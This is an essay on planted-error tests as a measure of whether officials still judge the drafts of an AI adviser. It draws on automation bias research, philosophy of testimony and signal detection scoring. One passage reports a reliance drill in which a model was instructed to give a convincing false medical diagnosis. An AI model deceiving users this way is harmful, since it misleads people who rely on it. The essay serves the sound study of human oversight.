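# Catching an AI adviser's mistakes as a test of human judgment

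## The question the test is meant to answer

Error-catching is a proposed test of whether a person who makes decisions with an AI system's help is still exercising judgment. A tester mixes wrong advice in with correct advice, or waits for the system to make a mistake, and records whether the person notices. The method grew out of research on pilots and plant operators who worked with automatic equipment.

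Suppose a minister has an AI adviser that reads the files and drafts every decision. Over a year she receives 1,000 drafts and signs nearly all of them. She may have read each one she signed and found it sound, or she may have stopped reading them partway through the year. Real governments have begun to give AI systems advisory roles. In June 2025 the ruler of Dubai announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the United Arab Emirates' cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page now lists it as an adviser on all federal, ministerial and government company boards.

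The minister is the principal, the person who receives the advice and has the authority to decide. The AI system is the adviser, and she may accept, change or reject its recommendations. When she acts against its advice, she overrides it.

### Why agreement shows so little

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 drafts are bad. A minister who reads everything and stops every bad draft signs 980. One who stops half of the bad drafts signs 990, and one who reads nothing signs 1,000. These ministers contribute very different things to their government, but their signing rates differ by at most two percentage points. Counting refusals does not help much either. A minister who sends back 20 drafts at random, for appearance's sake, also signs 980, but stops only 0.4 bad drafts on average.

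The same point in symbols: let *p* be the share of drafts that are bad, *h* the share of bad drafts she rejects, and *f* the share of good drafts she rejects. Her signing rate is then

1 − [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

Her ability to spot bad advice enters through *h*, and *p* multiplies it. As the adviser improves, *p* shrinks and the signing rate approaches 1 − *f*, whatever *h* may be. A careful judge and a rubber stamp both sign good drafts, so their signatures on good drafts hardly distinguish them. (Hardly, because even a careful judge sometimes rejects a good draft, and an unbroken run of several thousand signatures would be mildly suspicious.)

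The ministers differ on the bad drafts. The catch rate is the share of wrong advice that the principal identifies as wrong, and it ranges here from 100% for the careful reader to zero for the minister who reads nothing. To measure it, a tester needs advice known to be wrong. A planted error is a mistake that the tester puts into the advice on purpose, so the tester already knows where it is. A natural error is one that the adviser makes in ordinary use, and somebody has to find it before anyone can score the principal on it.

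There are other ways to answer the question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and asking overseers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Another method is to collect the human's judgment before the machine's answer can influence it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found a procedure of this kind more accurate than ordinary AI advice across all the datasets examined. The paper attributes this to the fact that advice requires people to tell accurate recommendations from inaccurate ones, which they do poorly, and that they also rely on the advice too little overall. So a minister can fail by overriding good drafts as well as by approving bad ones.

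Reliance can also grow without leaving a trace in the record of agreement. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a quantity ε, the fraction of a person's behavior that currently follows the advice. After each exchange,

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades with disuse. If both stay constant, ε settles at η / (η + δ); with η five times δ, the person ends up following the advice five times in six. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The equation is a deliberate caricature and nobody has fitted it to ministers. Its useful feature is that a message can raise ε while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway.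 An auditor who asked of each message whether it had changed the decision would find nothing.

Agreeing with an AI adviser is not in itself a fault. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends accepting an AI's recommendations by default once it has proved reliable, with a human arbiter in reserve for conflicts and errors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also decline to treat deference as harmful in itself. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that people were losing control of their own beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users appeared to send AI-drafted messages word for word, and a few later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Others may have sent their drafts unchanged because the drafts were right, and the copying alone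 does not distinguish the two cases.

### An adviser that obeys

The question becomes more pressing if the AI does exactly what its principal commands, as some safety researchers want. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent that treats the principal's spoken commands as part of the principal's power to correct it, so even one failure to obey would reduce that power. Such an agent would remove one familiar danger, that a machine will pursue its own aims against its principal's wishes.

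If an obedient AI adviser drafts an order and the minister signs it without reading it, the AI is following its own instructions. It will carry out any mistake in the draft, because the minister skipped the only step that could have caught it. Obedience protects against bad outcomes only to the extent that the instructions reflect the principal's own judgment.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, go further, arguing that oversight works only if the overseer reliably detects errors. They count unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones. This broader definition suits a minister, whose worst drafts may contain no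 false statements, but it complicates the test because someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

A dissenting view holds that the test focuses on the wrong person. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) accepts that a system can reshape an official's attention and confidence while the official keeps formal authority, but its central concern is whether the citizen affected by the decision can still understand and question it. A minister who catches every mistake might leave that citizen no better able to do so. The test measures the official's judgment and can't settle what the official owes to other people.

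### Automation bias

The minister's most likely failing is what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

Automation bias has two classic forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the adviser gave no warning. For example, a minister signs a document because her AI adviser, which normally flags legal problems, flagged none, although a warning from her own lawyers is in the file. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, the minister approves a contract with a firm the adviser recommended, although the attached accounts show that the firm is bankrupt.

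In both examples the contrary evidence was within her reach. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat access to such evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction with no conflicting instrument to consult has made an error without showing this bias. They also separate a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. A count of missed errors does not distinguish between these forms. They regard the weak form as something like negligence. In the strong form, the person gives the machine unwarranted authority.

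### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists described the problem decades before anyone had an AI adviser. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator mainly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Earlier studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The minister's signature may be like such a log entry. Taking over is also hard, because skills decay without practice and a failing plant demands more skill than one running normally.

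Her most serious point is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable.

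Bainbridge also considered artificially increasing the number of failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. She offered no data for this early objection to planted errors. The objection applies directly to reliance drills, which secretly worsen an AI's advice to see whether the user notices.

Her paper was an argument, but in 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a controlled comparison to test whether automation biases decision-making. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates sat at a simplified flight simulator for eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.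 Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, and said the gauges and map were always right.

There were 100 events. The aid was correct on 88, stayed silent on six, and gave a wrong directive on six.

| Events | Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on which the aid was silent | average number missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
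| 6 on which the aid was wrong | average number of wrong directives followed | 3.92 (65%) | no directives to follow |
| 88 on which the aid was right | average number of correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 | average number of correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 13 times as many of the silent events as the students without it, though both groups faced the same events. They also followed about two thirds of the wrong directives, although checking the instruments would have exposed every one. Only one participant followed none of them. The aided group still did better overall, because the aid helped more on the 88 events where it was right than it hurt on the other 12. An employer who looked only at total scores would keep the aid, with some justification.

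The students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. Those who followed more wrong directives tended to agree that the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) and that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). But they answered these questions after the trials, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done.

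A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies. Telling participants that they must verify every directive, adding a second crew member, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen did not significantly reduce commission errors. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

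Trained pilots, like students with ten minutes' practice, can act on a computer's error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. They then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

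These studies predate today's AI advisers. The 1999 aid showed short messages on a desktop screen, and participants could refute a wrong one by glancing at a gauge they knew to be always right. An adviser today writes pages of fluent reasons, and a minister rarely has such a gauge to check them against. Experimenters have since planted errors in the advice of language models, and the older percentages should not be used in place of their results.

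Two questions still carry over. First, if the minister catches a mistake in one draft, what does that prove about the hundreds of others she signed? Second, the students could always check the aid against a gauge, but does the test still work when the adviser is better at the task than the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes?

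## What a caught error shows, and what a missed one shows

Suppose a tester alters one of the minister's drafts so that it awards a contract to a firm that the attached accounts show to be bankrupt. She sends the draft back. It is natural to conclude that she is still judging, and the argument for this runs as follows:

1. The advice was wrong.
2. The minister rejected it.
3. Nothing but her own assessment of the advice explains the rejection.
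4. So she was assessing the advice.

The conclusion would follow even if the advice had been right, because people assess good advice too. The mistake matters because it makes the third premise easier to believe. Someone who doesn't read the drafts can easily send them back, but will struggle to pick out the bad ones.

Everyone can agree that hiring a bankrupt firm is a mistake, but a draft on school uniforms is harder to judge because the tester and the minister may disagree about the policy. The minister may also reject a draft for an irrelevant reason. If she sent back the bankrupt firm's contract because she wanted a firm from her own district, she did not catch the mistake. A tester who records only the rejection will count it as a catch, so it is better to ask her what was wrong with the draft.

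### Other ways to reject a bad draft

The most doubtful claim is that only the minister's own assessment explains the rejection. A minister who distrusts the adviser and rejects every draft will catch every planted error without reading any of them. So the tester can learn little from her catch rate without also knowing how often she rejects sound drafts.

A reviewer can also catch an error by luck. If she rejects one draft in ten at random, she has a 10% chance of rejecting a single draft with a planted error, but only a one in a thousand chance of rejecting all of three such drafts. One catch is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, much weaker than several catches by someone who seldom rejects good drafts.

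Surface cues are more troublesome, because more data doesn't remove them. A tester who plants errors by hand might, for example, leave a date in an unusual format. A minister who has learned to send back odd-looking drafts could then catch every planted error and raise no false alarms without reading any draft for its meaning. One control is to make harmless edits of the same kind to correct drafts. If she rejects those too, she is reacting to the editing.

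Inconsistency is a subtler cue. If the tester changes a figure in one paragraph but forgets the table that repeats it, a reader can catch the error just by comparing the two, as a proofreader would. An adviser that had made the mistake itself might have repeated it in both places.

If her secretary tips her off that the auditors are in this week, and she reads everything carefully for five days, her catches that week are real assessments. They show that she can judge, but not whether she ordinarily does. A bonus for each catch might also make her more careful than usual.

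Finally, she may have seen the answer before. This hardly weakens the test if she read about the bankruptcy in the newspaper, since applying what one knows is part of judging. It does weaken the test if the tester reuses an old exercise and she remembers which draft was bad.

Even if the tester has dealt with all of these problems, a single catch proves very little about the hundreds of other drafts the minister signed, because she may have read that draft and no other. But if the tester chose at random which drafts to alter, and the minister could not tell them from the rest, the altered drafts are a fair sample. Her catch rate on them then estimates how often she would have caught the same sort of mistake in any of the drafts. The estimate doesn't extend to other sorts of mistake, since a minister who catches most drafts involving bankrupt contractors might miss every bad statistic.

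### Reasons for missing one

When a minister signs wrong advice, the error she missed is weaker evidence about whether she was judging than a caught error would have been. Concluding that she was not judging assumes that anyone who was would have rejected the advice, but there are many ways to judge advice and still sign it.

A minister who misses a planted mistake may have had a good reason not to look. If checking a draft properly takes half an hour, she would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, to check all 1,000 and find 20 bad ones. If she decides to read every order that spends more than a million and sign the rest on trust, she is judging where her attention does the most good. She will then miss a mistake planted in a parking regulation, and the miss shows only that she kept to her policy. Giving up on checking would look the same from outside, but a tester can tell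 the two apart by having her write the policy down beforehand and then planting mistakes both in drafts she plans to read and in drafts she plans to sign on trust.

She may also lack the facts. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user with a convincing false answer about a breathless patient. The patient's second heart sound was widely split, a sign of a hole between the upper chambers of the heart (an atrial septal defect). The model answered that the patient had a narrowed valve and gave a plausible reason. A medical student who had never learned the sign would probably accept this answer, however carefully she read it.

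Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would solve more effectively alone. The student would have been guessing without the AI, so by this definition her miss may not be over-reliance. The tester would have to check how she does on such questions unaided. The paper rightly treats people who fail a drill as only potentially over-reliant.

Or she may notice the mistake and sign anyway. Perhaps she thinks it is too small to matter, or a coalition partner wants the contract. She may also see that the accounts contradict the adviser but assume that the adviser knows better, which is the strong form of automation bias. The first may not be a failing, and the other two are different failings, but all three look the same in a record of signatures.

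### Noticing, reporting and revising

Noticing a mistake means believing, or at least suspecting, that the advice is wrong. Reporting it means telling someone, and revising means changing the decision. A tester cannot observe noticing directly and has to infer it from reports and decisions, which may conflict.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured how far experts said they agreed with an AI separately from whether they changed their own scores. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts, all with a university degree and teaching experience, watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They worked alone in the first round. In the second, they saw the AI's score and reasons for each item, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change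 their own score.

The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with planted ones at least two points from the original. They discarded planted scores that an expert could not check from the video, or on which the experts had no clear consensus. That left 26 planted errors, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. The researchers told the experts in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors, which looked like ordinary output. An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with it 1 or 2.

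| What the expert did | Planted errors (312 ratings) | Correct AI scores (960 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI's score | 44% | 10% |
| Changed their own score | 21% | 17% |

General suspicion cannot explain the first row, since the experts objected more than four times as often to wrong scores as to right ones. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest error the scale allows.

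The second row looks worse because the experts changed their scores about as seldom when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without necessarily changing their own rating. This is accurate, but it doesn't mean the experts failed to act, since each had already given a score before seeing the AI's. An expert who gave a video a 4, saw the AI's 1, disagreed and kept the 4 had completely overridden the AI, but this is recorded in the table as no revision.

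About one in six of the experts' revisions on planted errors moved toward the planted score, which amounts to roughly 11 of 312 ratings. The experts failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but they seldom moved their own scores toward the AI's. Their own earlier judgment seems to have protected them, though the study had no group that gave scores only after seeing the AI's.

A minister who starts from the draft has no such protection. If she notices a mistake and does nothing, it becomes policy. The experts had scored the videos themselves in the first round, so they could spot a bad AI score by comparing it with their own. Their catches show that they had assessed the videos, which the procedure required anyway. The catches don't show whether the experts would have done so with the AI's score in front of them from the start, which is what matters for the minister.

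There is also some doubt about which scores were wrong. Scoring a lesson is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' blind scores agreed only moderately (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, settled the reference scores. Some apparent misses may therefore be honest opinions that the planted score was fair. This probably doesn't explain many of the misses, because a planted error drew lower agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time, and that figure barely changed when the researchers set the reference scores in four other ways.

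One unplanned case shows that people can miss an error without being careless. The narrator of a biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy it before the division begins. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The experts missed the error because they didn't know enough biology, and being more careful would not have helped.

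### Errors of fact, reasoning, omission and aim

Suppose the minister wants every village within 30 minutes of an emergency ward, and the adviser drafts an order to close a rural hospital. The draft could be wrong in four ways.

- **Fact.** The draft gives the hospital 4,000 patients a year, when it has 14,000.
- **Reasoning.** The draft argues that closure will save lives, because patients die more often there than in the capital. But the rural patients are older, and they will be no younger in the capital.
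- **Omission.** The draft leaves out that snow closes the only road to the next hospital every winter. (This is a gap in the advice, unlike the omission errors of automation bias, which are the user's own.)
- **Aim.** The figures are right and the argument is sound, but the plan minimizes the cost per patient. Closure does serve that goal, and it isn't hers.

Missing the factual error is the weakest evidence about whether she still decides. Ministers took their figures from civil servants long before AI advisers existed, and few people thought this put the civil servants in charge. She would presumably have acted differently if the number had been right.

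A flaw in the reasoning tests her judgment more directly, since she can often find it just by reading the page and thinking. Ignorance is less of an excuse here, though not everyone knows to ask about the patients' ages. If she misses several such flaws in a row, she is probably taking conclusions on trust.

Catching an omission is strong evidence of judgment. Suppose an AI adviser's draft doesn't mention snow on a valley road. The draft contains no clue to the omission, such as an odd date format, so a minister who asks about the road must have drawn on her own knowledge of the valley. But missing the omission shows little, because nobody thinks of everything.

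The error of aim bears most directly on the question. The minister can hand over the figures, and even much of the reasoning, and still decide what the hospital is for. She loses that role too if she signs a plan without noticing that it serves someone else's goal. This is hard to prove, because she may have read the draft, found the case for saving money persuasive and changed her mind, as ministers are entitled to do. A tester would need a record of her aims from before she saw the advice, and should ask her afterwards whether they had changed.

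One objection to this ranking is that whoever supplies the facts can steer the decision, so a minister who catches no factual errors may not really be deciding. This is true when the errors all favor the same option. If every wrong figure makes closure look better, the figures will lead her to choose closure, and the errors of fact together have the same effect as an error of aim. Scattered errors don't have this effect. A tester should therefore record which option the missed errors favor as well as how many there were.

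*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) draws a similar line in human communication. It holds that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. It argues that the greater danger usually lies in other people's interests and honesty, since others are mistaken no more often than we are. Errors of fact and reasoning are failures of competence. An error of aim is closer to a failure of benevolence, although an AI adviser can serve the wrong goal without ill will, for instance because the finance ministry configured it.

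Taking someone's word also seems more acceptable on some subjects than on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats it as uncontroversial that a friend's word can justify believing that a taco truck is open. It is much less clear that a friend's word alone can justify believing that eating the beef is morally wrong. The question of what a hospital is for is more like the moral question than the one about the taco truck.

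But experimenters often plant the kind of error that reveals least about who is making the decision. The wrong directives in the 1999 flight simulator were false reports about an aircraft, and the planted video scores in EduPanel were wrong by criteria that the researchers had set in advance. Neither experiment can show whether participants would have noticed advice that served the wrong goal.

### What a listener owes a speaker

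Philosophers have long argued about when a person may believe what someone else tells her, and part of the dispute is about checking. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) attacks the view that a listener may presume any speaker trustworthy unless something counts against it. Fricker thinks the listener must monitor the speaker throughout, so that "if there were signs of untrustworthiness, she would register them, and respond appropriately." This doesn't require a background investigation, and Fricker allows that most monitoring is unconscious.

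This condition is about what the listener would do, so she can meet it for years without ever rejecting anything. It requires her both to register a problem and to respond to it. A minister who sees the bankrupt firm's accounts and signs anyway has registered the problem but not responded to it.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's character Polyanna shows why the "would" matters. As Herbert (2025) retells the example in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Polyanna believes whatever anyone says. She accepts a report that she has no reason to doubt, but she would have accepted it even if she had had excellent reasons to doubt it. If she were the minister, she would approve every draft, and only a bad draft would reveal this. The best argument for planting errors is that they provide a bad draft to test her with.

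Fricker also holds that a listener needs positive grounds for trusting a speaker, and she argues that only a theory like hers can require monitoring. Goldberg and Henderson (2006) reject that argument in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*. On their view, a person may trust by default and still be disposed to detect untrustworthiness. Grodniewicz, in *Effective filtering*, quotes Goldberg's 2007 condition that the listener's acceptance must come from a process with "counterfactual sensitivity" to reasons for doubt. The listener need only be alert to such reasons, not search for them. By this standard the minister need not investigate every contractor, but she should react when the accounts in front of her show a bankruptcy.

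Sperber and colleagues call much the same state vigilance, and they describe it as the opposite of blind trust rather than of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still keep a low, mostly unconscious watch on everyone's path, and watch more closely when somebody behaves oddly. Vigilance takes effort, so people keep it to a minimum when little depends on the message. A minister who skims parking regulations but reads a declaration of emergency slowly is vigilant in this sense, and she will miss some of the errors planted in the regulations.

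These philosophers were writing about human speakers, and a listener has less to rely on with an AI adviser. Fricker thinks that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, while honest error is harder to detect and usually requires some knowledge of the speaker's strengths and weaknesses. She lets listeners presume competence only on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast. That presumption doesn't cover advice on a hospital closure, and an AI's false paragraphs can read as smoothly as its true ones. The minister therefore has to judge the advice by the adviser's track record and the content of the draft.

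People are not very good at this even with human speakers. Grodniewicz reports that people tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, although they do reject statements that plainly contradict what they know. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes from lie-detection research that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. Fricker replies that laboratory studies don't reproduce the settings in which people ordinarily listen to one another, but Grodniewicz rejects this reply as too demanding. The studies also concern lies, which differ from mistakes in a draft because the minister can compare the draft with documents.

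Herbert argues that where most speakers are honest, accepting what they say without monitoring already produces mostly true beliefs, so reliability cannot be the reason for requiring people to monitor. The same holds for a good adviser. If 980 of 1,000 drafts are sound, a minister who signs them all unread is right 98% of the time. Anyone who wants her to keep judging the drafts needs another reason. One is that the 20 bad drafts may do harm out of proportion to their number, which a count of true beliefs leaves out. Another is that the public gave her the decision and expects her to answer for it.

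If judging is a disposition of the kind that Fricker and Goldberg describe, then catching an error is not necessary for it. The minister may meet no errors, or only errors she has no means of seeing. Nor is a catch sufficient, since suspicion, luck or a stray date format can produce one. It is evidence, and its strength depends on how much likelier a rejection is from a minister who is judging than from one who isn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which a catch should multiply the odds that she is judging. The same division, done with the probabilities of signing, gives the factor for a miss. With invented figures:

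| Planted error | Rejected by a minister who is judging | Rejected by one who isn't | A catch multiplies the odds by | A miss multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the draft's title calls the firm bankrupt | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard: the argument ignores the patients' ages | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.7 |

A minister can catch the easy error by glancing at the title, so catching it proves little, but missing it strongly suggests that the minister wasn't thinking about the draft. A minister who catches the hard error has almost certainly been thinking about the draft, but one who misses it may have been thinking just as hard.

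## How to score error-catching

A catch rate means little by itself, since a minister who rejects every draft unread catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) states that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." So a tester also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct drafts that the minister marks as wrong.

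Suppose two ministers each receive 1,000 drafts, 20 of them bad, and both catch 16 of the bad ones. The first also rejects 49 of the 980 good drafts (5%), while the second rejects 588 (60%). About one in four of the first minister's rejections is a bad draft, compared with about one in 38 of the second's. The second minister's staff will soon stop taking her rejections seriously.

Scoring by overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because when errors are rare it can rank someone who never looks for them above someone who catches most of them. The first minister decides correctly on 947 of the 1,000 drafts, while one who signs everything unread decides correctly on 980.

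### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory offers a better way to combine the two rates. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the 1950s to study how people pick out a weak signal, such as a faint tone, from noise. Here the signal is a mistake in the advice.

Suppose the minister feels some suspicion about every draft. Bad drafts make her more suspicious on average, but her suspicion varies, because a good draft may contain a surprising figure and a bad one may read well. On a line from no suspicion to certainty, good and bad drafts form two overlapping bell curves. The minister picks a point on the line, her criterion, and sends back every draft beyond it. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well she tells bad drafts from good ones, wherever she sets the criterion.

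Nobody can see these curves, but a tester can work back to them from the two rates with a function called z. It turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is −1. Then

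d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c belongs to someone who needs strong evidence before she objects, and a negative c to someone who objects readily. For the two ministers:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | 80% (z = 0.84) | 5% (z = −1.64) | 2.5 | 0.4 |
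| Second minister | 80% (z = 0.84) | 60% (z = 0.25) | 0.6 | −0.5 |

A d′ of zero would mean that a minister rejects good and bad drafts equally often, and the second minister isn't far above that.

The catch rate can also change while d′ stays the same. A minister with a d′ of 2 could produce any of these results:

| Criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object (c = 1) | 50% | 2% |
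| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% |
| Quick to object (c = −1) | 98% | 50% |

If her prime minister threatened to dismiss her over the next bad order, she might move from the first row to the second. Her catch rate would rise by 34 points, but she would be no better at telling bad drafts from good.

The EduPanel experts, who scored teaching videos with an AI's help, disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, which means the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well, and a c of about 0.7, which means they were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the planted scores but also objected to 29% of the correct ones.

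Whether they should have objected more often depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best criterion. In words, the minister should reject a draft when her degree of suspicion is at least this many times likelier to come from a bad draft than from a good one:

(share of good drafts ÷ share of bad drafts) × (stakes on a good draft ÷ stakes on a bad draft)

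The stakes are the benefit of the right decision plus the harm of the wrong one. With 980 good drafts and 20 bad ones, the first factor is 49. If rejecting a good draft were as harmful as signing a bad one, a minister with a d′ of 2.5 would do best to catch only about 38% of the bad drafts, because catching more would mean rejecting too many good ones. If signing a bad draft were 49 times as harmful, the two factors would cancel, and she should use a neutral criterion, which would catch about 89%. A low catch rate can therefore be good policy, and a tester who criticizes it must first say how harmful each kind of mistake is.

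An adviser can also shift a person's criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three groups saw the AI's recommendation, with or without further aids, and all three needed less evidence than the unaided group before saying the theme was present (their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower). A fourth group explored the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from the unaided group's. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

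Benk and Miller counted a hit when someone recognized a theme, whether or not the AI had recognized it. Their d′ therefore measures skill at the puzzle, not how well people caught the AI's mistakes. Readers of this literature have to check what the researchers treated as the signal before interpreting a d′.

Averages over right and wrong advice can mislead too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in words to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance", which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

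### Unfair drafts and disputed answers

The tester must know which drafts are wrong to make any of these calculations. This is easy when the error is a false figure. Langer and colleagues also apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs, where the score depends on the chosen standard of fairness.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which an AI system picks job applicants for interview. The supplier promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the shortlist fails the supplier's standard. An overseer who approves it has missed an error by that standard. She might answer that one more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal,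 so the gap proves nothing.

She would have some support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that European non-discrimination law would not bind her to the supplier's number, because courts have relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes the 80% threshold as a crude test that flags some acceptable practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. It also notes that the threshold isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

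The dispute directly affects the score. Suppose a tester shows the overseer 20 shortlists that fail the 80% standard, and she believes that only a ratio below 70% is unfair. If half of the 20 fall between 70% and 80%, she will approve those ten and reject the other ten. She has made no mistakes by her own standard, but the tester records a catch rate of 50%. A second overseer who simply overlooked half of the unfair shortlists would get the same score.

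One solution is to teach everyone the standard first. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, a series of studies on gender discrimination. Participants learned a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserved a pay raise. They then reviewed decisions they believed a panel of human supervisors had made, and flagged those that might be biased. The researchers counted a decision as a signal if it refused a deserved raise or granted an undeserved one.

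The harm done by a decision had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on the criterion. Participants became suspicious more readily when an employee had lost a raise than when an employee had gained one. Stereotypes about who discriminates against whom also affected judgments through the criterion. If the same is true of ministers, a tester who plants only unjust refusals will overestimate how well ministers detect injustice in general.

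Teaching participants the rule makes d′ easy to compute but narrows what d′ measures. A participant who thought the company's rule was unfair still had to apply it to score well. A minister's job includes deciding what is fair, so such a test leaves out part of the judgment a minister needs.

### Holding firm against wrong advice

Experiments on AI advice often use a rival score, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call relative self-reliance. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The score covers only the cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formula, which amounts to

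held-firm score = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

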